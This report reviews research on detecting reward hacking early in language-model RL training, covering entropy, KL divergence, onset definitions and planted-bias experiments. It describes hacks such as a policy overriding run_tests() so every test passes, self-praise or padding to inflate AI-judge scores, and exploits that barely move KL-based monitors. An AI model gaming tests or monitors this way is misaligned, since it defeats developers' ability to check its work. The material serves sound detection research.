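# Early warning signs of reward hacking in reinforcement learning training metrics

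## What reward hacking is and what an early warning must do

Reward hacking occurs when a model in reinforcement learning earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some procedure gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is almost always a proxy for what the developer wants. A developer who wants working software rewards code that passes a set of tests, and a developer who wants helpful answers rewards answers that a second model rates highly. If code passes the tests without working, or an answer gets a high rating without helping anyone, training makes that output more likely too.

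*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a Google Research paper on predicting when hacking will take over a training run, explains why developers want early warning. It cites a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that loopholes in training environments had begun to outpace the ability to filter or fix them. It also warns that hacking in training may generalise to harmful actions at deployment.

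The easiest warning to obtain would come from metrics that training software already logs, such as how far the model has moved from its starting point, how uncertain it is about its next word, how long its outputs are, and how widely its rewards vary. Practitioners watch these metrics, and some claim that trouble appears in them well before it appears in the score. That claim may not hold for reward hacking in particular.

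### The training loop

Engineers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In each training step, the software samples outputs, called rollouts, from the policy for a batch of prompts. A scoring procedure then gives each rollout a number, the proxy reward. Finally, an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps, each using fresh rollouts from the updated policy.

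The proxy reward can come from a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic test. A reward model is a separate network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. An AI judge is a general language model that grades outputs against written instructions. Automatic tests include unit tests for code and checks against the known answer to an arithmetic problem.

Automatic tests have the best reputation of the three. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's handbook based on the author's own runs with one or a few GPUs. Verma favours automatic tests because a program takes few resources to run, returns the same score every time and is hard to sway with flattery. But Verma also points out that a checkable reward is still a proxy wherever the check differs from the goal. The clearest hack in the handbook exploited a reward made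 entirely of automatic checks.

Many current runs, including most of Verma's, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts, often 8 or 16. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, and a clip limits how far any one update can push these probabilities. If four rollouts earn 0, 1, 0 and 1, their advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. If all four earn 1, or all four earn 0, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

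KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference policy, a frozen model, usually the one training started from. Policy entropy measures the policy's average uncertainty over its next token. When entropy is near zero, the policy writes almost the same thing every time.

### A hack in code and a hack in text

Suppose a training environment asks for a Python function and grades it by calling run_tests(), a function that holds the test cases. The environment loads its own run_tests() first and the policy's code second, so a rollout can include a new run_tests() that does nothing. Python keeps the later definition, the environment calls it, no test fails, and the rollout receives full reward whatever the rest of the code does. According to Deng and colleagues, the hacks that researchers have documented in coding runs include manipulating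 evaluation logic and exploiting test harnesses.

GRPO can spread such a trick quickly. On a hard problem, seven of eight rollouts might make a real attempt and fail, while the eighth overrides the tests. The eighth gets a reward of 1 against a group mean of 0.125, so its advantage is about 2.6, while each failed attempt gets about −0.4. The eighth rollout would get the same advantage if it had solved the problem.

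Suppose an AI judge grades text answers for helpfulness and tends to give longer, more confident answers higher marks. Padding an answer, or ending it with a sentence that says it is complete and accurate, can then raise the reward. Verma describes a cruder, related failure in which the reward favors surface features such as length, keywords or format, and the penalty on drift from the reference policy is weak. The outputs degrade into loops or nonsense while the reward holds or climbs, and scores from a separate AI judge not used in training keep falling. According to the handbook, this failure appears between steps 50 and 150 of a typical run.

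Both cases are hacks because of the gap between the proxy reward and true performance, which is success at the intended task as measured by a check that training does not optimise. Reward hacking raises the proxy reward in ways that leave true performance flat or lower it. Real learning also raises the proxy reward, so a rise in reward alone is not evidence for or against hacking. The hack rate is the share of rollouts that exploit a flaw in the proxy reward.

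### Leading, coincident and lagging signals

In this report, an early warning is one that comes before the onset of hacking, the training step at which hacking counts as having begun under a stated rule. Deng and colleagues, for example, use the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. A leading signal moves before the onset, a coincident signal moves with it, and a lagging signal moves after it. Lead time is the onset step minus the step at which an alarm first fired. If an alarm first fires at step 60 and the onset is at step 90, the lead time is 30 steps, which may or may not be enough for someone to inspect the run and intervene.

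Besides giving lead time, a signal must not fire in runs where no hack follows. An alarm that fires in every run will precede every hack, but it will be useless. Evaluating a signal therefore requires counting its false alarms, which are alarms that no hack follows within a stated window.

Whether a signal is early depends on the event it is meant to predict. Verma also sorts signals by timing, with entropy and measures of behaviour changing first, KL divergence and clipping next, and reward and held-out evaluation last. One of the measurements behind this ordering comes from four unsuccessful runs of a search agent, a model that answers questions by calling a search tool. The number of search turns per question spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Turn count was therefore an early signal of a fall in reward, but this doesn't show that it gives early warning of hacking, because a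 successful hack keeps the reward high.

### The practitioners' claim

This report tests a claim from the handbook's chapter on reading a training dashboard. Verma writes that most failed runs show signs of failure 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks, on five panels that people tend not to watch.

| Panel | Warning pattern | Starting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy, per token | Steady slide from about 0.4 towards 0.05 or lower | Below 0.10 for about 10 consecutive steps |
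| Mean reward and its standard deviation | Standard deviation falls towards zero | No number |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | Sudden spike | About 0.5 |
| Gradient norm, the size of the change that the loss calls for | Spikes | Clip at 1.0 |
| Format-error rate | Growing share of outputs that the software cannot parse | No number |

Verma offers these thresholds as starting points and tells readers to measure their own. Verma advises setting each threshold before the run and acting when a reading crosses it, without waiting for the problem to show up in the reward. The gradient clip differs from the other entries because it is a cap that the software applies at every update. It limits damage even when no one is monitoring the run, and a healthy run can hit it often.

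In the handbook's example of the dashboard in use, Verma trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, to repair bugs in real code repositories. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. The standard deviation of the reward went to zero, KL divergence spiked, and the outputs became identical and shrank to around four tokens. Verma reports that the drop in entropy was visible about 30 steps before the reward made the failure obvious. An engineer using the entropy threshold could have stopped the run early and saved compute.

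### Failed runs and hacked runs

That run failed because the policy collapsed, not because it hacked the reward. The policy narrowed to a single kind of output, the rollouts in each group stopped differing, the advantages went to zero, and learning stopped. Entropy and reward spread are natural metrics for detecting collapse because they measure whether the policy still explores and whether the groups still provide anything to learn from. Both can stay normal during reward hacking, since the optimiser is still successfully increasing the reward.

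The handbook's clearest hack shows the difference. Verma trained a search agent on a reward with five terms. One scored the overlap between the final answer and the correct one, and another rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text. The other three penalized too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The software added the terms together, so a rollout could gain on four of them with a wrong answer. At step 500, exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1000, the training score was about 0.50 and accuracy had dropped to about 19.9%, while the share of answers grounded in retrieved text still looked healthy at about 88%. The reward collapsed only at step 1302, when outputs ran long and hit the length limit. Doubling the limit did not help, and the reward collapsed again at step 1416.

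An alarm that fired the claimed 30 to 100 steps before the reward broke would have fired between steps 1202 and 1272, at least 200 steps after the loss of accuracy was on record. It would have warned of the collapse, but only after the hacking had begun. (Verma writes that reward and accuracy split at around step 1302, but the timeline in the same chapter shows accuracy well down by step 1000.)

This is one run, and the timeline does not include the number of questions behind the two accuracy figures. The seven-point drop could be noise if there were few questions. Elsewhere in the handbook, Verma puts the 95% margin at about 4 points either way for 500 questions and 16 points for 36. The chapter also gives no readings of entropy, KL divergence or gradient norm for the hacked stretch, so readers cannot tell whether any of those panels moved first. Held-out accuracy, which exposed the hack,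 is not one of the five panels.

The rest of the failure catalogue also mostly covers problems other than reward hacking. Verma labels only one of its seventeen main entries as reward hacking, the descent into repetition. In another, which the handbook calls reference drift, the policy gains reward by exploiting the reward function while KL divergence climbs without limit. Most of the others are collapses, wrong settings or infrastructure faults, including a disk that fills with checkpoints, the saved copies of the policy. KL divergence is also the only one of the five panels that the dashboard chapter connects with hacking, and there Verma names instability as the other likely cause of a spike. A claim about "most failed runs" could therefore be accurate for these failures and still tell a reader very little about hacks. Moreover, the reward holds or rises in both hacking entries, so the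 reward curve has no break for a warning to precede.

Even when reward rises while held-out accuracy falls, the cause may not be reward hacking. Verma records this pattern in runs where the training loss included text returned by a tool, which taught the policy to recite that text, and in runs where training and evaluation used different prompt formats. Both are setup bugs that changing the reward would not fix.

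Verma does not report how many false alarms these thresholds raised, such as healthy runs that crossed one and recovered, and the dashboard chapter does not say how many runs the 30-to-100-step figure is based on. In the handbook's comparison of ways to stabilise a larger model, entropy fell to between 0.05 and 0.08, below the suggested floor, while accuracy on held-out problems was still rising in one of the best runs. Verma acknowledges that a rule that stopped runs on entropy alone would have ended that run, and later advises treating low entropy by itself as a reason to look closer.

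Verma lists tripwires for reward hacking among the handbook's open questions, noting that "no automatic detector exists yet". Verma proposes an experiment with an alarm that compares the reward with exact-match accuracy during training. The alarm would need frequent held-out evaluation, which takes compute that the five panels do not, and it could fire only once the two curves had begun to separate. Accuracy would already be lagging behind the reward by then, so the alarm would at best detect reward hacking as it happens.

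## Choosing what counts as the start of a hack

An alarm has a positive lead time if it fires before the onset of hacking and a negative one if it fires after. The training logs record when the alarm fired, but someone has to define the onset, because hacking rarely begins at a single moment. A few rollouts in a thousand exploit the flaw, then a few in a hundred, then most of them, and any of these shares could count as the start. Choosing a threshold that puts the onset 50 steps later adds 50 steps to every signal's lead time, even though the signals haven't changed. An engineer who chooses the threshold after looking at the signals can therefore make almost any of them look early.

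An alarm's settings can also create lead time. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) gives an example from outside reward hacking, in networks that suddenly start to generalise long after memorising their training data. It tests detectors that learn a baseline over an opening window and fire when a metric rises well above it. For one metric, the detector fired as soon as the window closed in at least 14 of 15 runs. Its median lead was 10,000 steps with a 2,500-step window, 7,500 with a 5,000-step window, and 2,500 with a 10,000-step window. Window and lead add up to 12,500 steps every time, so the lead time reflected only when the detector was first allowed to fire. It also fired in all five control runs that never generalised.

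### The rules in use

Write H(t) for the hack rate at step t and C(t) for the share of rollouts that do the task correctly.

One rule puts the onset at the peak of true performance, the step where C(t) is highest. After that step, training makes the model worse at its job, which is what a developer most wants to avoid. The rule also works for hacks that nobody has described yet. But true performance can peak for other reasons, including the setup bugs described in Verma's handbook. When the curve is flat near the top, noise can shift the peak by many steps. Nobody can recognise the peak until performance has been falling for a while.

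Threshold rules use the hack rate instead. Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which H(t) ≥ τ, for some chosen τ. They set τ to 0.5 and call the result t50. If a run never reaches the threshold, they record its last step as the onset. This suits their goal of forecasting onsets, but it would distort measurements of how early alarms occur. A false alarm at step 50 of a clean 400-step run would receive a lead time of 350 steps. Anyone measuring lead time has to keep runs without an onset separate.

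One noisy reading can also trigger a first-crossing rule. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, guard against this by requiring a hack rate of at least 0.25 at two consecutive evaluations.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) counts a run as hacking at any step where the hack rate H(t) exceeds the success rate C(t), or where C(t) is below half the starting model's rate (below about 6% in the paper's coding environment). The first such step gives an onset. The second condition covers runs in which a monitor penalises hacking and the policy satisfies it by no longer solving problems. A signal might predict that kind of breakdown but miss an ordinary hack, so a study of early warnings should log the two conditions separately.

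Comparing hacks with successes also makes the threshold depend on how hard the problems are. A hack rate of 16% counts as the start if 15% of rollouts are correct, but if 45% are correct, the hack rate has to reach 46% or the correct share has to fall. Wong and colleagues found that hacking began about 70 steps later on average when they trained on easier problems. Some of that delay may come from the higher threshold.

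Two teams can use the same threshold and still disagree about the onset if they label rollouts differently. Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both study the loophole in which the policy writes its own run_tests(). Deng and colleagues check each submission against hidden test cases, typically dozens per problem, and then check whether the policy's run_tests() is harmful, meaning that it passes a placeholder that only returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is weaker than the hidden tests. They count a rollout with a harmful run_tests() as a hack even if its code solves the problem. Wong and colleagues put working code with an overridden test function in a separate category from reward hacking.

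Deng and colleagues use a much stricter definition in their other environment, where the hack is to hard-code the examples shown in the prompt. A rollout counts as a hack there only if it passes every visible example and fails every hidden test. A program that passes even one hidden test goes into the "other" category, which lowers the measured hack rate and makes t50 later.

### A planted bias and a joint rule

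With most rewards, nobody knows in advance which flaw the policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting the flaw themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, covers training in which an AI judge scores answers against written criteria. The proxy reward has two parts:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

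The clean score comes from an ordinary AI judge. A separate judge checks for one planted feature and sets b to 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it does not. The feature is a particular word or phrase (lexical bias), a warm or blessing phrase (tone bias), praise of the answer itself (self-praise bias) or a fixed three-part layout (format bias). Training uses only the combined reward, but the researchers log both parts. They use the clean score as their measure of true performance, although the judge that produces it has biases of its own.

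The onset of a hack is the first step at which the smoothed values of two quantities, the reward gap and shortcut prevalence, both reach their thresholds. The reward gap, G(t), is the average of proxy reward minus clean score over all rollouts at step t. Shortcut prevalence, M(t), is the percentage of high-scoring rollouts (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the planted feature, according to text-matching rules. M(t) is undefined at any step with fewer than 20 high-scoring rollouts. To smooth each quantity, the researchers average it over five steps, from two before t to two after.

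Wang and colleagues compute the onset with twelve pairs of thresholds so that the result doesn't depend on a single pair. The pairs combine gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They take the most common onset as the reference onset, choosing the earlier step if there is a tie. The earliest and latest onsets form an interval around it.

They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. With four biases on each dataset, there were eight settings, and hacking occurred in six of them.

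| Dataset | Planted bias | Reference onset | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

Tone bias on VerInstruct and format bias on HealthBench produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those settings for the policy to find it within the available training steps.

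Four of the six intervals are under 15 steps wide, so the choice of thresholds hardly matters in those runs. It matters a great deal in the format run, where the three-part layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence and the interval is 142 steps wide. An alarm at step 350 of that run would be 49 steps after the reference onset but 93 steps before the latest of the twelve onsets. The reference onset is the earliest of the twelve in five of the six runs, so it is a strict test of whether an alarm is early.

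The reward gap depends on the hack rate. Every rollout with the planted feature gains exactly 0.5 and every other rollout gains nothing, so G(t) is half the share of rollouts that earn the bonus. A gap of 0.08 means that 16% earn it, and a gap of 0.12 means 24%. The joint rule is therefore close to a hack-rate threshold of about one rollout in five, with an added check that the feature is common among the highest-reward answers. It places the start of a hack much earlier than t50 does.

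Neither quantity measures whether true performance has stopped improving. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising bias term alongside a clean reward that is flat or falling, but their onset formula omits the clean reward, so a good answer that happens to contain the rewarded word still counts towards the onset. In the lexical run on VerInstruct, some answers used the rewarded words before any shortcut had become established, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason for the run's wide interval.

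However, a rule based only on a fall in performance could miss real harm. The HealthBench run with lexical bias finished at 44.4 on that benchmark, above the model's 42.8 before training but below the 47.4 of a run with no planted bias. The hack appears to have reduced the improvement from training. Developers can detect that kind of loss only by comparing against a clean run, which they seldom have.

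Five of the paper's authors also labelled 120 answers from four of the runs as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, without seeing the training step or the reward. Pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. This is good evidence that people can recognise the planted shortcuts consistently, but weaker evidence that hacking began at step 301 rather than step 443. The authors warn against treating the onsets as absolute human ground truth.

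### One alarm, five lead times

The rules can disagree about whether an alarm was early at all. Take an invented run with an evaluation every 20 steps:

| Step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 30 | 34 | 38 | 41 | 43 | 42 | 39 | 34 | 27 | 20 | 14 |
| Hacks (%) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 21 | 29 | 38 | 52 | 66 |

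Suppose a training metric sets off an alarm at step 125. To apply the CHERRL rule, suppose also that each hack earns a planted bonus of 0.5, that the high-scoring rollouts are exactly the hacks and the correct answers, and that no smoothing is needed. The reward gap at step 120 is then 0.105, and 21 of every 60 high-scoring rollouts (35%) contain the shortcut. Eight of the twelve threshold pairs put the onset at step 120, and the four with a gap threshold of 0.12 put it at step 140.

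| Onset rule | Onset | Lead time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of true performance | 80 | −45 |
| CHERRL's joint rule | 120 (interval 120–140) | −5 (+15 at the latest onset) |
| Hack rate of 25% at two evaluations in a row | 140 | +15 |
| Hacks outnumber correct answers | 160 | +35 |
| t50 | 180 | +55 |

The alarm is 45 steps late under one rule for when the hack starts and 55 steps early under another. This 100-step difference is as large as the longest warning in the 30 to 100 steps Verma claims, so such a claim means little until its author says which event counts as the start of the hack.

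The rule should depend on what the alarm is for. If an engineer wants to stop the run while the current policy is still the best one, the peak is the right reference, and this alarm missed it. If the engineer wants to keep hacks from taking over the training batch, t50 is reasonable, and the alarm leaves 55 steps to act. For a warning meant to come before damage, t50 is too late, since true performance in this run had already fallen from 43% to 20% by then. A fair test would also report lead time against the peak or a low hack-rate threshold.

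Published results have the same ambiguity. Beigi and colleagues trained a coding model on a reward with known loopholes and questioned its checkpoints about them. Their warning score crossed its threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before their onset at step 164. But the share of solutions passing the full tests had peaked near step 100, so the warning came about 24 steps after performance began to fall. The lead time would be longer than reported if it were measured to t50, because the hack rate was only about 0.40 at step 180.

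### When true performance cannot be observed

All of these rules need some measure of which rollouts are correct or which are hacks. CHERRL's reward gap needs a clean judge running beside the biased one, and an ordinary run has no clean judge. Developers then have to use a substitute, and each substitute delays when they can tell that hacking has begun.

The delay is the wait until the next check plus the time the check takes. The compute figures from Deng and colleagues imply about 3.8 minutes per training step for their 4-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. At that speed, a 20-minute check finishes about five steps after it starts, and a day-long check finishes almost 380 steps after it starts. Many of the runs in this literature last about 400 steps.

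Held-out tests add the least delay where the task allows them. Deng and colleagues could label every rollout at every step because each coding problem came with hidden test cases. If the tests are too slow to run at every step and run every 25 steps instead, an onset can be detected 25 steps late, plus the time the tests take to run. A rule that requires two evaluations in a row adds another 25 steps.

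For tasks without tests, people can read a sample of rollouts to estimate the hack rate. With 50 rollouts and a true rate of 25%, the 95% margin is about ±12 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 25% from 17%. With 200 rollouts the margin falls to about ±6 points, but at two minutes each, reading them takes nearly seven hours, during which training advances about 105 steps at the speed above. Human review can therefore date the start of a hack afterwards, but in a short run it will often finish too late for anyone to intervene.

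A stronger AI judge can grade the same 200 rollouts in minutes, so its delay in steps can be close to that of automatic tests. The larger risk is that it shares the weaknesses of the judge used in training, because a judge that misses the hack will date the onset late or never. Wong and colleagues studied runs in which the policy had learned to get hacks past one judge. That judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. These results come from three training seeds and have wide error margins.

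The CHERRL runs give similar reason for caution. The policy trained on VerInstruct with self-praise bias scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by an AI judge, the hacked policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hacked style happened to suit that judge's preferences.

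A practical compromise is to run the AI judge at every checkpoint and have people grade a small random share of the same rollouts, to catch when its labels stop matching theirs. Wong and colleagues did a one-off check like this in a medical-advice environment, where human labels matched an AI judge's on 96% of 50 answers (95% interval 86.5% to 98.9%). The check needs to be repeated during training because their coding runs showed that a judge can lose accuracy as the policy changes. Keeping the rollouts and checkpoints also lets people date the onset more precisely afterward, so a slow check can still help measure lead time accurately even if it came too late to save the run.

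## Reading KL divergence from the reference policy

KL divergence has the most direct connection to reward hacking of the metrics that training software already logs. A policy that hacks must write things the reference policy seldom wrote, and KL measures that kind of change. *KL divergence explosion*, a page in the documentation of the training monitor rlwatch, describes runaway divergence from the reference as "usually the prelude to reward hacking". But KL also rises in runs that go well, and an exploit can become the policy's dominant behavior while adding very little to KL.

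### What the logged number measures

At each position in an output, the KL between the policy and the reference policy is

token KL = Σ π(token) × log[π(token) / π_ref(token)]

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference, the sum runs over all possible tokens and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The sequence KL of a whole output is the sum of the token KLs along it, averaged over the outputs that the policy writes. Nobody can add up every possible output, so training software estimates the figure from the rollouts it already has.

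The usual KL estimators are computed from r, the reference probability of a sampled token divided by its policy probability. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes k1 and k3 as the most common in practice. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) explains k2, which varies less between samples than k1 but is biased, and then shows how to remove the bias. The table gives an example with two possible tokens and a true KL of 0.144 nats.

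| | Token A | Token B | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Reference probability | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| k1 = −log r | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 = ½(log r)² | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 = r − 1 − log r | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

True KL is never negative, but k1 is negative for token B. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that a simple sampling estimate has high variance and can be negative for a whole batch. Dips below zero in a k1 chart are therefore sampling noise.

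k3 is never negative and usually varies less, but it can spike when the policy is nearly certain of its next token. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.999 where the reference gives it 0.5. Almost every sample has a k3 of about 0.19, well below the true KL of 0.69. About once in a thousand samples the policy draws the other token, r is 500, and k3 for that one token is about 493. The long-run average is correct, but in a batch of 1,000 tokens a single draw of this kind adds half a nat to the mean.

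According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is an unbiased estimate of KL only for tokens sampled from the policy being scored. For other tokens, it still measures a difference between the two models but no longer estimates KL. Software that makes several updates on one batch of rollouts breaks this condition after the first update.

Output length changes the reading too. At 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token output has a sequence KL of 20 nats. If outputs grow to 800 tokens and the per-token figure stays the same, sequence KL doubles to 40 nats. Alarms on KL and on length can therefore both fire because of one change, and an engineer shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence. (Length often grows for a reason of its own, because many reward models favour long answers.)

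Averaging per token removes this link but can hide a change. If the extra 400 tokens are predictable padding at 0.01 nats each, sequence KL rises from 20 to 24 nats while the per-token average falls from 0.05 to 0.03. An engineer who logs both figures next to mean length can tell these cases apart.

### Why drift can predict damage

The classic evidence for using KL divergence as a warning sign comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements. They then trained a policy against each proxy without a KL penalty and used the gold model to measure true performance.

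As KL grew, the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with

gold reward = d × (α − β log d), where d = √KL

and α and β are constants for a given setup. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The curve is flat around it. At half or twice the KL of the peak, the gold reward is still within 8% of its best value, and it returns to its starting value only at 7.4 times the peak's KL.

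They also found that KL grows roughly with the square of the step number when there is no penalty. If the gold reward peaks at step 100, KL reaches half its step-100 level at step 71, twice that level at step 141 and 7.4 times that level at step 272. An alarm set at half the step-100 level would fire 29 steps before the peak. An alarm set at twice that level would fire 41 steps after the peak, but still before most of the damage.

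An engineer can use this only after finding where the peak is, and KL alone doesn't show that, because it keeps rising smoothly while the gold reward peaks and falls. The constant β changed with the size of the proxy reward model, so the peak moved too. Two policies, of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same KL, so a threshold measured on a small policy might also apply to a larger one trained on the same reward model. It won't apply to another optimisation method. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, achieved the same improvement as reinforcement learning at a much lower KL.

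The same formula also fits results outside reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which, for best-of-n and similar sampling methods, true reward has at most one turning point as KL grows. Under those conditions, once true reward has risen and started to fall, further increases in KL only lower it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the work of Gao and colleagues as its closest empirical predecessor.

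### Distance as a hack detector

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether distance from a trusted policy can separate bad policies from good ones. They trained policies on flawed rewards to control simulated cars or set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. In one traffic task, the reward used average speed instead of commute time. Larger policies learned to stop a car on the on-ramp so that traffic on the highway never had to slow down.

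For each task, Pan and colleagues chose a small or medium-sized policy with acceptable true reward as the trusted policy. They ran the policy under test and, at regular points, compared its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situation. They measured the gap with either Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, or Hellinger distance. A policy's anomaly score was either the mean or the range of this gap over a rollout. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one (50% is chance).

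| Task and reward flaw | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic merge, only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
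| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. In the epidemic task, the range worked much better than the mean, perhaps because the harmful policies differed from the trusted one only at certain moments and averaging diluted the difference. An engineer wouldn't know in advance which detector to use.

The samples are also small. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies give 21 pairs to compare, so 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report F-1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problems caught. On that task, every detector's best F-1 was 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies.

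The comparison used finished policies of different sizes, so the results don't show how early a warning would come during training. A detector could separate finished policies perfectly and still react too late.

More recent work on language models questions the use of KL as a monitor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes tracking KL as the default but insufficient. KL counts all differences in output alike, so a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone that a reward model favours while barely changing the total. The survey adds that severe overoptimisation routinely occurs even under strict KL limits. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also treats the usual KL penalty as too restrictive and introduces a separate tool for diagnosing hacking during training. Neither paper's argument includes a detection rate for KL.

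Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, measured a different kind of drift, in the main directions in which training changes the policy's weights. These directions shifted substantially more in hacking runs than in clean ones. Constraining updates to directions from a clean reference delayed the hacks in their mathematics experiments. The comparison with clean runs makes this stronger evidence than a chart from a single hacked run, but a difference between whole runs doesn't establish that the shift comes before the hack.

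### Level, growth rate and acceleration

An engineer can set an alarm on the level of KL, its growth per step, or its acceleration (the change in that growth). Suppose sequence KL follows 0.001 × t², the quadratic pattern that Gao and colleagues saw without a penalty. At step 100, KL is 10 nats and growing by 0.2 nats per step. At step 200, it is 40 nats and growing by 0.4 nats per step. An alarm on the level or the growth rate will eventually fire in such a run, whether or not the policy is hacking the reward.

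Acceleration stays at 0.002 throughout, so a change in it would mean more, but it is hard to measure. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, an estimate of acceleration from three neighbouring readings has noise of about 1.2 nats, about 600 times the true value. Plotting √KL is more practical, because quadratic growth becomes a straight line and an upward bend is easy to see.

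rlwatch takes another approach. Its default rule compares the current KL with the mean and standard deviation of the last 100 steps, after a warm-up of 20 steps. It issues a warning when KL is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean and a critical alert at 4.5. The number of standard deviations above the mean is the z-score.

This rule is almost blind to smooth growth. Suppose KL grows without noise as t^p, starting from zero at the beginning of a window that ends at step T. Treating steps as continuous:

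- The current reading is T^p.
- The mean over the window is T^p / (p + 1).
- The standard deviation is T^p × p / [(p + 1)√(2p + 1)].
- The z-score is the current reading minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which simplifies to √(2p + 1).

Linear growth therefore reaches a z-score of 1.73 and quadratic growth reaches 2.24. The score reaches the warning line of 3 only at p = 4. The scale of the growth cancels out, so a run whose KL climbs ten times as fast gets the same score. The score also drops as the window moves along the curve, because a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. With quadratic growth, it falls to 1.81 by step 400. Exponential growth can trigger the warning only if KL doubles about every 17 steps or faster.

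Sudden jumps do trigger the rule. If KL jumps from one steady level to a higher one and stays there, the warning lasts about ten steps. By then the new readings make up a tenth of the window, so the z-score falls back to 3 and the warning stops, even though KL is still at the higher level.

According to the documentation, slow drift can go undetected, so the software has an option to freeze the baseline once the first window is full. But with a frozen baseline, a healthy run without a KL penalty would trigger a false alarm soon after the freeze. If KL has grown from zero since the start of training, it crosses the warning line near step 137 with linear growth and near step 111 with quadratic growth.

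Noise also causes false alarms. Even if KL is flat and its noise follows a normal distribution, about one reading in 740 will be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. Over the 380 monitored steps of a 400-step run, that gives roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Exploits that barely raise KL

Suppose the reference policy would use some exploit once in a million outputs, and training makes the policy always use it on 2% of prompts. On those prompts, the extra KL is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Averaged over all prompts, it is only 0.28 nats. If ordinary drift has brought sequence KL to 20 nats, the exploit adds 1.4%, which is easy to miss in a noisy metric. Over 400-token outputs, the increase averages 0.0007 nats per token.

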